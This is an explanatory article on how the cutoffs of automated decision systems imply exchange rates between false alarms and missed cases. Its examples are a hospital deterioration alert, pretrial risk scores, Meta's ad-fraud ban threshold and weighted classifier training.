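# Auditing the exchange rates between harms implied by automated decision thresholds

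## How a cutoff sets a price between two errors

Many automated systems, such as a bank's fraud filter, a hospital's early-warning alert or a pretrial risk tool, give each case a score and trigger an action when the score passes a decision threshold, or cutoff. Acting is sometimes a mistake, and so is doing nothing. The cutoff determines how many mistakes of one kind the system will make to avoid one mistake of the other kind. This number is the cutoff's implied exchange rate, or implied rate. It exists whether or not anyone chose it, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it. Auditing a system here means calculating this rate and comparing it with other evidence about how bad the two harms are.

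Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, runs an alert of this kind called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour a statistical model uses the electronic record of each adult on a general ward to estimate the chance of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward within 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes the response when the estimate reaches 8%. A nurse working remotely reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician may then order a transfer to intensive care.

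An alert has four possible outcomes. If it fires for a patient who was about to deteriorate (a true positive), the team has more time to respond. If it fires for a patient who would have been fine (a false positive), it wastes the nurses' and physician's time and may take that time from someone else on the ward. It may also not fire for a patient who is getting worse (a false negative) or for one who needs nothing (a true negative). Both kinds of error matter. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports staffing of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital. It also reports that only 3–4% of Kaiser's admissions needed a transfer to intensive care, but those patients accounted for up to a quarter of hospital deaths.

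### From the cutoff to the rate

Let p be the probability that a case needs the action. Let B be the benefit of acting on a case that needs it, compared with leaving that same case alone, and let H be the harm of acting on a case that does not. Acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, so it pays when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H.

At the cutoff, written t, the two sides are equal. A case exactly there is the marginal case, for which acting and not acting come out the same. Setting p = t and rearranging gives

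t / (1 − t) = H / B, or equally t = H / (H + B).

Inverting the ratio gives B/H = (1 − t)/t. This is the implied rate, the number of unnecessary actions that together carry the same weight as one missed case under the rule. It is 0.9/0.1, or nine, at a cutoff of 10%, and 11.5 at Kaiser's 8%.

| Cutoff t | Unnecessary actions accepted per needed one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 8% | 11.5 |
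| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Lowering a cutoff from 50% to 45% raises the exchange rate by about a fifth, while lowering it from 10% to 5% more than doubles it. A narrow range of cutoffs can therefore imply very different values. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study of a model that classifies cell samples, treats any cutoff from 5% to 30% as sensible for sending a sample to expert review. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 needless reviews, and at 30%, as much as 2.33.

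The formula holds only if t is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out positive. The displayed score may not be a probability. In Kaiser's two-hospital pilot, the alert fired at a score of 8, which meant a predicted risk of 8%. After the calculation moved to different software, the alert still fired at 8% risk, but that risk appeared as a score of 5. Anyone who read the 5 as a percentage would have calculated an exchange rate of 19 instead of 11.5.

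The formula does not include the model's performance. Dummett, Adams, Scruth and colleagues (2016) describe the pilot in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* and report a sensitivity of 25%, the share of deteriorations that the alert caught. Escobar and colleagues report 49%. The cutoff is 8% in both accounts, so the implied rate is 11.5 in both.

The rate of 11.5 wasted responses per useful one also applies to patients right at the cutoff, not to the average patient who triggers an alert. Most patients who trigger an alert are above the cutoff, so the ratio across all alerts should be lower. Dummett and colleagues report a slightly lower ratio, with 10 to 12 evaluations for each deterioration found, of which 9 to 11 are wasted. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model does better than never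 acting exactly when the event rate among the flagged cases exceeds the cutoff. The pilot alert meets this condition, though not by much, because its event rate of one in 10 to 12 is 8.3% to 10% and its cutoff is 8%.

### Using the rate to compare rules

Medical statisticians already call this number an exchange rate. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a cutoff t of 10%, and so regards missing such a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The rate allows both kinds of error to be combined in one measure, net benefit, which is true positives minus t/(1 − t) times false positives.

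Suppose their hypothetical test is given to 1,000 men, 100 of whom have a dangerous cancer, and that it catches 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Biopsying the flagged men finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. If nine unnecessary biopsies count as much as one cancer found, those 90 cancel out 10 of the cancers, leaving 30. Biopsying everyone finds all 100 cancers but leads to 900 unnecessary biopsies, which cancel out all 100, so it is no better than biopsying no one. A doctor with a 5% cutoff would count the same 900 biopsies as equal to about 47 cancers and would much prefer biopsying everyone to using the test.

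### What counts as the benefit

B is the part of the illness's harm that acting removes, minus any harm the action itself does. It is easy to overstate by counting all the harm of the illness. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, about as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of the people who take it. The drug breaks even for a patient whose risk is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug twice as effective would break even at 5%, so better treatment lowers the cutoff even if nobody's values change.

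For a patient who would have had a heart attack without it, the first drug prevents 0.10 heart attacks on average and causes 0.01 side effects, so B is 0.09. For a patient who would not have had one, H is 0.01. The rate is therefore nine to one, which is what a 10% cutoff implies.

An established tradition deliberately does not subtract the side effect from B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scheme, which it traces to Angstrom. Every action has a cost C, whether or not the case needed it, and every missed case has a loss L. The best cutoff is then C/L, so a 10% cutoff makes the loss ten times the cost, where the net formula gives nine. Both accounts are valid, but they compare different things, and the gap matters at high cutoffs. A 50% cutoff makes the two errors equal under the formula above, but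 makes the loss twice the cost in the cost-loss scheme. Flores and colleagues can therefore say that a 50% cutoff for prostate cancer treatment makes death exactly twice as bad as erectile dysfunction. From here on, the implied rate is the net one, (1 − t)/t.

### Where the result comes from

The medical version goes back to two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who asked in 1975 how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their model, which assigns a value to each of the four outcomes and defines B and H as differences between pairs of these values. The resulting cutoff is 1/(1 + B/H), which is equivalent to the formula above. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. This replaces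 the single cutoff with two, and testing is worthwhile only between them.

In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) reaches the same result. It starts from a table of costs, one for each combination of prediction and truth, and derives the cutoff that minimises expected cost. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. He also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision, and that for a two-way decision the table reduces to one number. This simplifies an audit but also limits it, because the cutoff gives only the ratio of benefit to harm, not the size of either. A 10% cutoff, for example, fits a benefit of nine lives against a harm of one life, and also a benefit of nine dollars against a harm of one dollar.

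Elkan adds that standard learning methods, which are built to maximise accuracy, in effect use a 50% cutoff. This sets a one-to-one exchange rate between the two errors, probably the most common rate to be used without anyone choosing it. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy made up more than half of the measures researchers used to judge yes-or-no classifiers, and judging by accuracy counts both errors as equally bad. *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*, a help page for Google's What-If Tool for probing classifiers, calls equal error costs "very rare in the real-world", though they are the tool's default setting.

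### Implied, meant and right

Auditors can ask what exchange rate between harms a cutoff implies, what rate its designers intended, and what rate would be right. They go wrong when they use evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

Kaiser's alert threshold implies a rate of 11.5 wasted responses per missed deterioration, but the record suggests that its designers were thinking mostly about workload. Dummett and colleagues list a working group whose job was to set the threshold in view of its effect on clinicians' work. They say that staff agreed on the 8% before launch and found 10 to 12 evaluations per case an acceptable load. Escobar, Turk, Ragins and colleagues (2016), in *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals*, write that the priority was to avoid alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alarms that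 they stop responding to them. Nobody in these accounts asks how many pointless bedside visits are worth accepting to prevent one death. The 11.5 is not an accident, since clinicians did accept a number close to it, but they accepted it as a limit on their workload and might well have accepted twenty with twice as many nurses.

A statistical rule for choosing a cutoff can imply an exchange rate that its user never intended. Cutoffs for medical tests are often chosen to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of healthy people the test correctly clears) minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this choice implies a ratio between the harms of a missed case and a false alarm, and that the ratio depends only on how common the disease is. If the disease affects 10% of the people tested, a missed case counts as nine times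 as bad as a false alarm, and if it affects 1%, 99 times as bad. A researcher who uses the index for both diseases therefore weighs missed cases very differently in each, probably without holding either view.

Whether an exchange rate is right depends on how much good the action does and how much the harms matter to the people who bear them. Good outcomes alone don't show that the rate is right. Escobar and colleagues found that patients whose condition reached the alert level were less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the system was running than at those where it was not yet running (adjusted relative risk 0.84). This is decent evidence for having the alert, but it doesn't show whether a cutoff of 6% or 12% would have been better than 8%, because no hospital in the comparison used those cutoffs.

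An exchange rate between errors can be stated without money, as in nine biopsies for a cancer or 11.5 wasted responses for a deterioration. Elkan notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Dollars are useful for comparing cutoffs in different fields, but they have to come from outside the rule. The usual benchmark is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in the coming year, the group would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

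A VSL makes it possible to check whether a cutoff is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that an early response saves one life in every 20 real deteriorations. At $10 million a life, B, the benefit of catching one deterioration, is $500,000. An 8% cutoff then makes sense only if a false alarm costs $500,000 divided by 11.5, or about $43,000, which is a lot for a chart review and a bedside visit. If the true cost were $500, the formula would put the cutoff at 0.1%, and the alert would fire for much of the ward. Nurses would soon stop answering it, which would raise the cost of a false alarm above $500.

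## Reading the rate from a published cutoff

An auditor who knows a system's cutoff can invert it in seconds. The answer is right only if the score is a true probability near the cutoff, the system has just two options, and the cutoff came from weighing harms rather than from a staffing limit or a legal constraint. Most of the work lies in checking these conditions. The auditor should

1. find the cutoff that actually operates,
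2. check calibration near it,
3. list the actions the system can take,
4. establish how much of the harm the action prevents, and
5. invert, using the formula that the earlier answers call for.

Many published cutoffs are on scales that don't directly give a probability. COMPAS, a risk tool that some American judges consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial, gives scores from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, note that a score of 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. To work out the exchange rate this cutoff implies, an auditor needs the share of defendants scored 5 who go on to reoffend. Even scores shown as percentages may not be true probabilities. If the developer gave missed cases extra weight in training, a displayed 50% may correspond to a much lower risk. If the operator keeps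 the cutoff secret, the auditor has to estimate it from decisions and their outcomes.

### Calibration near the cutoff

Suppose a fraud filter blocks payments scored 10% or higher, but only 5% of the payments scored 10% are fraudulent. The designers may have meant to accept nine needless blocks for each fraud stopped, but at the cutoff the filter makes 19. If 20% of those payments were fraudulent, it would make only four. The actual exchange rate therefore depends on the observed frequency of fraud at the cutoff, while the score shows the rate the designers intended, if they had one in mind.

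The check has to use cases scored near the cutoff, since a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong there. It also needs more data than people usually expect. If an auditor finds 500 past cases scored close to 10%, and 50 of them turned out positive, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%. The implied rate could then be anywhere from 6.9 to 12.5. Cases just below the cutoff are the most useful, because nobody acted on them. Above the cutoff, a successful action may have prevented the outcome the auditor is trying to count.

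A rule can treat people unequally even when its scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that COMPAS passes the usual test of calibration in Broward County, Florida, where 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. They then describe a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. In both groups 20% reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only black defendants. The cutoff implies a rate of 2.33 needless detentions per needed one for both groups. That rate does not describe how the official treats white defendants, because the official ignored information that would have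 put some of them above the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose. They did find that an ordinary statistical model predicted violent reoffending in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS, so the tool was leaving some information unused.

### Predicted harm and preventable harm

A risk score forecasts harm, while an action prevents some share of it, and the two are easy to confuse. Let an action cost C for everyone who receives it. Let L be the loss if the predicted harm happens, and let e be the share of such losses that the action prevents. Acting on a case with probability p saves p × e × L on average and costs C. At the cutoff these are equal, so

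t × e × L = C, which gives L/C = 1/(t × e).

A 10% cutoff implies that L/C is 10 if the action always works, and about 33 if it prevents only 30% of losses. In the second case, whoever set the cutoff is treating one loss as being as bad as about 33 actions, whether or not they realise it.

| Share of losses prevented (e) | Actions equal to one loss, at a 10% cutoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
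| 30% | 33 |
| 10% | 100 |

The net rate, (1 − t)/t, is still nine in every row. It compares a needed action with a needless one, and a needed action that prevents 30% of losses is worth only 0.3L − C. Nine is therefore the correct number of needless actions per useful intervention, but reading it as nine per death or per heart attack would be badly wrong. The heart drug that Vickers and colleagues discuss prevents only a tenth of heart attacks. Its net rate is also nine, but one heart attack weighs as much as 100 courses of treatment.

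The cost-loss scheme that Flores and colleagues adopt assumes that acting on a case always prevents the loss, so e is 100%. Few real interventions come close. If the 16% lower risk of death that Escobar and colleagues linked to Kaiser's alert is used as a stand-in for e, the 8% cutoff implies that one bad outcome is as bad as about 78 alerts, compared with 12.5 if every alert worked. The stand-in is very rough because the 16% refers to deaths and the 8% to deteriorations.

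A pretrial detention cutoff can't be read directly as an exchange rate either, though for a different reason. Corbett-Davies and colleagues express the cost of detaining one person, c, in violent crimes prevented, and show that the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c. A 20% cutoff would then make one violent crime equal to five detentions. But they measure risk as the chance of an arrest for a violent crime within two years, and detention prevents crime in the community only while it lasts. If a defendant spends three months in jail and the risk is spread evenly over the two years, detention prevents an eighth of that risk, and the same 20% cutoff makes one crime equal to 40 detentions.

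The share prevented can also vary between people with the same score. Of two patients at 10% risk, one may have a condition that early treatment usually reverses (e of 50%) and the other a condition that it seldom reverses (e of 5%). A single cutoff equates one death with 20 actions for the first patient and 200 for the second. If the hospital valued both deaths equally, it would rank patients by expected benefit, which would mean a lower risk cutoff for the first.

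### Cutoffs that come from staffing

A team that can review only 500 cases a day reviews the 500 with the highest scores. The last case it reaches may have a 12% chance of being real on a quiet day and 20% on a busy day. Reading an exchange rate from those chances gives 7.3 wasted reviews per useful one on the quiet day and four on the busy day, though nobody's values have changed.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every quota for the share of defendants detained matches exactly one value of c that produces the same decisions. In either case, the marginal person detained has a probability c of reoffending. An auditor who sees only the cutoff therefore can't tell whether it reflects a judgement about the harms or a shortage of beds, and has to ask how it was set.

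A staffing cutoff still puts limits on the exchange rate. Suppose the 501st case, the best one left unreviewed, has a 12% chance of being real. If the team would review it given more time, then a useful review is worth *at least* 7.3 wasted ones to the team. The budget sets the other limit. If another review would cost $50, catching one more case would cost about $417. A manager who could hire another reviewer and declines is acting as though a catch is worth less than that. The audit should therefore examine the staffing budget, which reflects the exchange rate here.

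Teams with a fixed quota also have less reason to check calibration, because only the order of the cases affects what they do. Flores and colleagues point out that measures of ranking quality do not reflect calibration. They add that such measures suit a quota only if more people would benefit from the action than the quota allows. If fewer would, the team fills its quota with some cases that are not worth reviewing, and 7.3 overstates what a useful review is worth.

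### Fairness constraints and group cutoffs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a policymaker who wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible under a formal definition of fairness. *Statistical parity* requires jailing the same share of each racial group, while *predictive equality* requires jailing the same share of those in each group who would not have committed a violent crime. For both definitions, they prove that the best rule gives each group its own cutoff. In their example, the rule detains black defendants once their risk reaches 20% and white defendants once it reaches 10%.

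Inverting each cutoff gives four needless detentions per crime prevented for black defendants and nine for white defendants. Taken literally, these rates imply that needlessly detaining a black defendant is more than twice as bad as needlessly detaining a white defendant. But the policymaker may think all needless detentions are equally bad and also want the two groups to be detained at similar rates, which would explain the gap between the cutoffs. Both readings fit the same cutoffs, so an auditor needs to know whether the policymaker was trying to keep detention rates similar.

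If the cutoff was adjusted for fairness between groups, the audit should report a second exchange rate, between crime and equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate it from 3,377 Broward County defendants, holding the share detained at 30%. A single cutoff detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black and 14% of white defendants. They estimate that statistical parity, which closes the 22-point gap in overall detention rates, raises violent crime by released defendants by 9%, or about 0.4% for each percentage point. Predictive equality, which closes the gap among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, raises it by 7%. A weaker version of parity, which compares only defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, raises it by 4%.

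The argument that a single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard is right if the score measures the same thing, and detention does the same harm, in each group. The authors assume that detention harms everyone equally, because individual harm is hard to estimate, and they measure crime by arrests. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, a single cutoff detains members of that group at a lower risk of actual crime, and the implied rates differ between groups.

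### Three options instead of two: Meta's advertising rules

Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. Likely fraudsters below that cutoff can keep advertising, but they have to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions, a surcharge Meta calls a "penalty bid".

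For a cutoff this high, it is easier to state the rate the other way round, as t/(1 − t). At 95% this is 19, so Meta appears to treat banning one honest advertiser as equal to leaving 19 fraudulent ones alone. People outside the company don't know whether 95 in 100 advertisers with that score are actually fraudulent. If the true figure were 90 in 100, the rate would be 9, and if it were 99 in 100, the rate would be 99.

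The larger problem is that the fraudulent advertisers are not left alone. At the 95% line Meta is choosing between a ban and a surcharge, so the cutoff compares only the *differences* between the two. Let L be the loss that a fraudulent advertiser would cause with no restriction. Say that a ban prevents a share b of it and a surcharge a share s. Let H be the harm that a ban does to an honest advertiser and h the harm that a surcharge does. Banning is better when

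p × (b − s) × L ≥ (1 − p) × (H − h),

and at a 95% cutoff this becomes H − h = 19 × (b − s) × L.

| Loss a ban prevents (b) | Loss a surcharge prevents (s) | Extra harm of a ban to an honest advertiser, relative to L |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 19 |
| 100% | 50% | 9.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 5.7 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.9 |

The naive 19 holds only if bans work perfectly and surcharges do nothing, and neither is likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, quotes the state's allegation that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it has a new email address or phone number, which would put b well below 100%. As for s, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that tests after the surcharge began showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. He didn't say how large either effect was, so the corrected rate could be almost any number below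 19. The surcharge must also start at some lower score. That cutoff would show how Meta weighs a surcharge against doing nothing, but Reuters gives no figure for it.

The equation also leaves out Meta's revenue, which a ban removes and a surcharge partly keeps. Suppose that banning an advertiser instead of surcharging it would save users $1,000 if the advertiser is a fraud, which averages $950 at the 95% cutoff. That cutoff makes sense if Meta ignores its revenue and thinks a ban would cost an honest advertiser $19,000 more than a surcharge. It makes equal sense if Meta gives honest advertisers no weight and the ban would cost the company $950. We can't tell from the cutoff alone which explanation is right. Stone's tests don't settle it either, because they compare the surcharge with no surcharge, and the cutoff depends on how the surcharge compares with a ban.

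The limit on lost revenue is better evidence that money mattered. According to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. A manager noted that the limit covered revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake. It therefore counts a dollar lost from a fraudster the same as a dollar lost from an honest shop, although the 95% cutoff depends entirely on the difference between them.

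A binding limit would also work like a staffing quota. The team would reach it before banning every advertiser worth banning, so the limit would determine the real cutoff. Another document put Meta's revenue from the scam ads with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team made no mistakes, $135 million is less than 4% of that. This comparison probably understates what the team could do, because other advertisers would buy some of the freed space, so removing $135 million of scam ads would reduce revenue by less than $135 million.

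Other rules in the documents also affect the cutoff. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. An exchange rate can't be calculated from strike counts, because they aren't probabilities. But unless a strike against a big advertiser is much weaker evidence than one against a small advertiser, the big spenders have a higher cutoff, and the 95% figure applies to only some of Meta's decisions.

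Meta disputes much of this. Stone said the documents gave a selective view and the 0.15% came from a revenue projection, not a hard limit. If he is right, the figure can't be read as a quota, though it would still show what the company expected enforcement to cost. He also said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and he called the internal estimate that 10.1% of 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive". A Meta executive has since said "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of that year's revenue, a share The Media Leader puts at $5 billion to $7 billion.

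No independent source has yet confirmed the two figures. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, repeats them from the Reuters investigation. So does Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in California in May. The county argues that Meta could reject ads it has already identified as likely scams, and so is profiting from them. It also alleges "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof so far, that Meta can raise the 95% cutoff to hit revenue targets. If that is true, the cutoff would reveal very little about how Meta weighs fraud against wrongful bans, because it would be set to meet revenue targets.

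In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' ads on Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In September Meta asked a court to dismiss another, arguing that its terms of service never promised to keep users from seeing any misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Rhode Island sued Meta in October, partly over the higher prices for suspected fraudsters.

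Meta (2026) plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from advertisers with verified identities by the end of the year, up from 70%. Verification should make it harder for a banned fraudster to come back, which raises b. The same 95% cutoff would then imply a higher weight on honest advertisers than before, so if Meta's values stay the same, the cutoff should come down. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That total doesn't show how many likely fraudsters remained just under the cutoff.

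### Reporting a range of rates

After these checks, an auditor will often have a range rather than a single number. Disagreement between patients and doctors about how bad a side effect is widens the range, and so does the institution's attitude to risk. The formula assumes an institution that cares only about average outcomes, but *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* shows that the best cutoff for a risk-averse institution may be higher or lower, depending on how common positive cases are and on the ratio of the costs.

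Decision curve analysis was designed for cases where people do not agree on a rate. The analyst calculates each model's net benefit at every cutoff in a plausible range and plots it alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. A model with the highest net benefit across the whole range is the best choice for anyone whose values imply a cutoff within it.

The hypothetical prostate test of Vickers and colleagues, with its 40 cancers found and 90 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 men, shows how this works.

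| Cutoff | Net benefit of using the test | Net benefit of biopsying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.3 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 30.0 | 0 |
| 15% | 24.1 | −58.8 |
| 20% | 17.5 | −125 |

Biopsying no one always scores zero. The test scores higher than biopsying everyone or biopsying no one at every cutoff from 6.9% to 30.8%, so it is the best of the three for any doctor who thinks a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An auditor can report that range without deciding whether the right number is eight or ten.

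When curves cross inside the range, someone has to combine the cutoffs into one score. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is a natural candidate. Up to a constant factor, it equals a model's average regret, the extra loss compared with perfect prediction, over all cutoffs from 0% to 100%. Flores and colleagues discuss a 2017 objection by Assel and colleagues that this average gives weight to cutoffs no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues instead average only over a chosen interval from a to b. They move every prediction below a up to a and every prediction above b down to b, calculate the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment, and divide by b − a. Moving the predictions doesn't change treatment decisions at cutoffs within the interval. If the plausible cutoffs run from 5%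 to 20%, a patient at 60% gets the same treatment as one at 20% whichever cutoff the doctor uses.

They prefer this to averaging net benefit. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and the value of a true positive depends on how bad the side effects of treatment are, which varies with the cutoff. Averaging it over cutoffs therefore adds up units of different sizes. Their version fixes the harm of a missed case and lets the harm of treatment vary.

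One test of the method uses tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Published guidance has put the cutoff for offering it at 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which implies exchange rates from 59 down to 32. The test compared four models on data from a US screening consortium, including one tuned to a 2% cutoff during training. Over all cutoffs, the tuned model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with an average regret about 18% lower. An auditor who relied on the Brier score would therefore have rejected the model that did best over the range of published cutoffs.

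The method relies on the same assumptions as the cutoffs it averages. The scores have to be true probabilities, and the missed-case loss has to be the same at every cutoff. Someone also has to choose the interval from a to b. In the tamoxifen example, the ranking stayed the same under small changes to the interval but reversed as the interval widened towards the full scale.

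## Rates written into training weights and cost functions

The tamoxifen comparison included a model that its builders had tuned to a 2% cutoff during training, so an exchange rate of 49 shaped the model before anyone chose a cutoff for its scores. Developers can set a rate this early by penalising one error more heavily than the other while a model is learning. In a system that plans a series of actions, they can instead assign a cost to each outcome and have a computer search for the plan with the lowest expected cost. Both methods leave a number in the code that an auditor can read directly, but the finished system may trade the two harms at a very different rate.

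### How a training weight changes the scores

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a penalty on each training example that grows as the probability it gave to the right answer falls. The standard penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. A developer who wants fewer missed cases multiplies the penalty on positive examples by a weight, W. If the true chance that a case is positive is q, the score that minimises the expected penalty is no longer q but

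s = Wq / (Wq + 1 − q).

The table applies this to a pneumonia detector trained with W = 99. The last column gives the rate implied by a cutoff at each score.

| True chance of pneumonia | Score after 99-to-1 training | False alarms accepted per case found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 999 |
| 1% | 50% | 99 |
| 10% | 92% | 9 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |

A training weight of 99 on positive cases produces an exchange rate of 99 only if the operator acts on every score above 50%. For a weight W and any cutoff s, the rate is W × (1 − s)/s. Suppose a hospital uses this weight and thinks a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it mistakes the score for a probability and sets the cutoff at 10%, the resulting rate is 891 false alarms for each additional case found, because the weight and the cutoff both count the harm of a miss. If an engineer first recalibrates the scores to match observed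 frequencies, the rate depends only on the cutoff.

A training weight may reflect how rare a disease is rather than a judgement about harm. *CheXNet* (2017), which introduced a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, weighted each pneumonia image by the share of images without pneumonia, and each other image by the share with it. The ratio between the weights is then the number of negative images per positive one. Developers do this so that a model doesn't ignore a rare disease. With a 50% cutoff, this weighting implies the same exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms as the Youden index. Smits showed that this rate depends only on how common the disease is.

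A weight based on a disease's frequency in the training data can change when someone filters the images, even though a missed case is just as harmful. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) used the same X-ray archive as *CheXNet* but kept only images with a single label. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of their training images, compared with about 1% in *CheXNet*, so the *CheXNet* formula would have given a weight of roughly 330 instead of 99. They used 99 and say that either the harm of a missed case or the rarity of the disease could justify that weight.

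### Weighted training against adjustment afterwards

Autor and his co-authors Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx tested whether weighted training works best when the weight is exactly what users want. Suppose a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can train with the 99-to-1 weight, or train without a weight and apply the formula above to the finished scores. The two methods give the same scores if the model learns the same things from the images either way. Many developers expect weighted training to do better because the weight can influence what the model learns. Autor and his co-authors call this the "aligned learning premise", and their experiments contradict it.

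They trained a 121-layer neural network on about 64,000 X-rays, 70% of the 91,324 with a single label. They trained it five times with each method, making 40 passes through the data each time. They scaled the weights so that both methods started from the same expected loss, which kept the size of the weights from affecting the comparison. Then they measured both on new images by the *weighted* loss, which weighted training tries to minimise. They repeated the test with the extra weight on other conditions, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. For the photographs, they used a vision transformer instead and put the extra weight on the hardest category.

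| Category with 99-to-1 weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
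| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Lower losses and higher decision scores are better. The decision scores give 99 times the credit for a correct answer on the weighted category. Adjusting afterwards cut the loss in every row, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. For pneumonia, the worst run with adjustment (0.755) had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training (0.796). The runs overlapped only for infiltration, the most common of the four lung and heart conditions. The decision scores changed less, since a better probability changes the answer only if it crosses a boundary.

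The paper explains the result by separating choosing from learning. Choosing means picking a score given what the model has already learned, and the weight gets this right. Learning means finding features in the images that separate sick patients from healthy ones, and the weight can impair this. In the table of scores above, raising a patient's chance of pneumonia from 10% to 50% raises the score only from 92% to 99%. Telling two such patients apart hardly changes the penalty, so training does little to improve that distinction. If all the weight is on pneumonia, the best strategy is to answer "pneumonia" every time and learn nothing. The paper acknowledges that weighting strengthens the reward for learning at very extreme probabilities, so it could still help on easy tasks.

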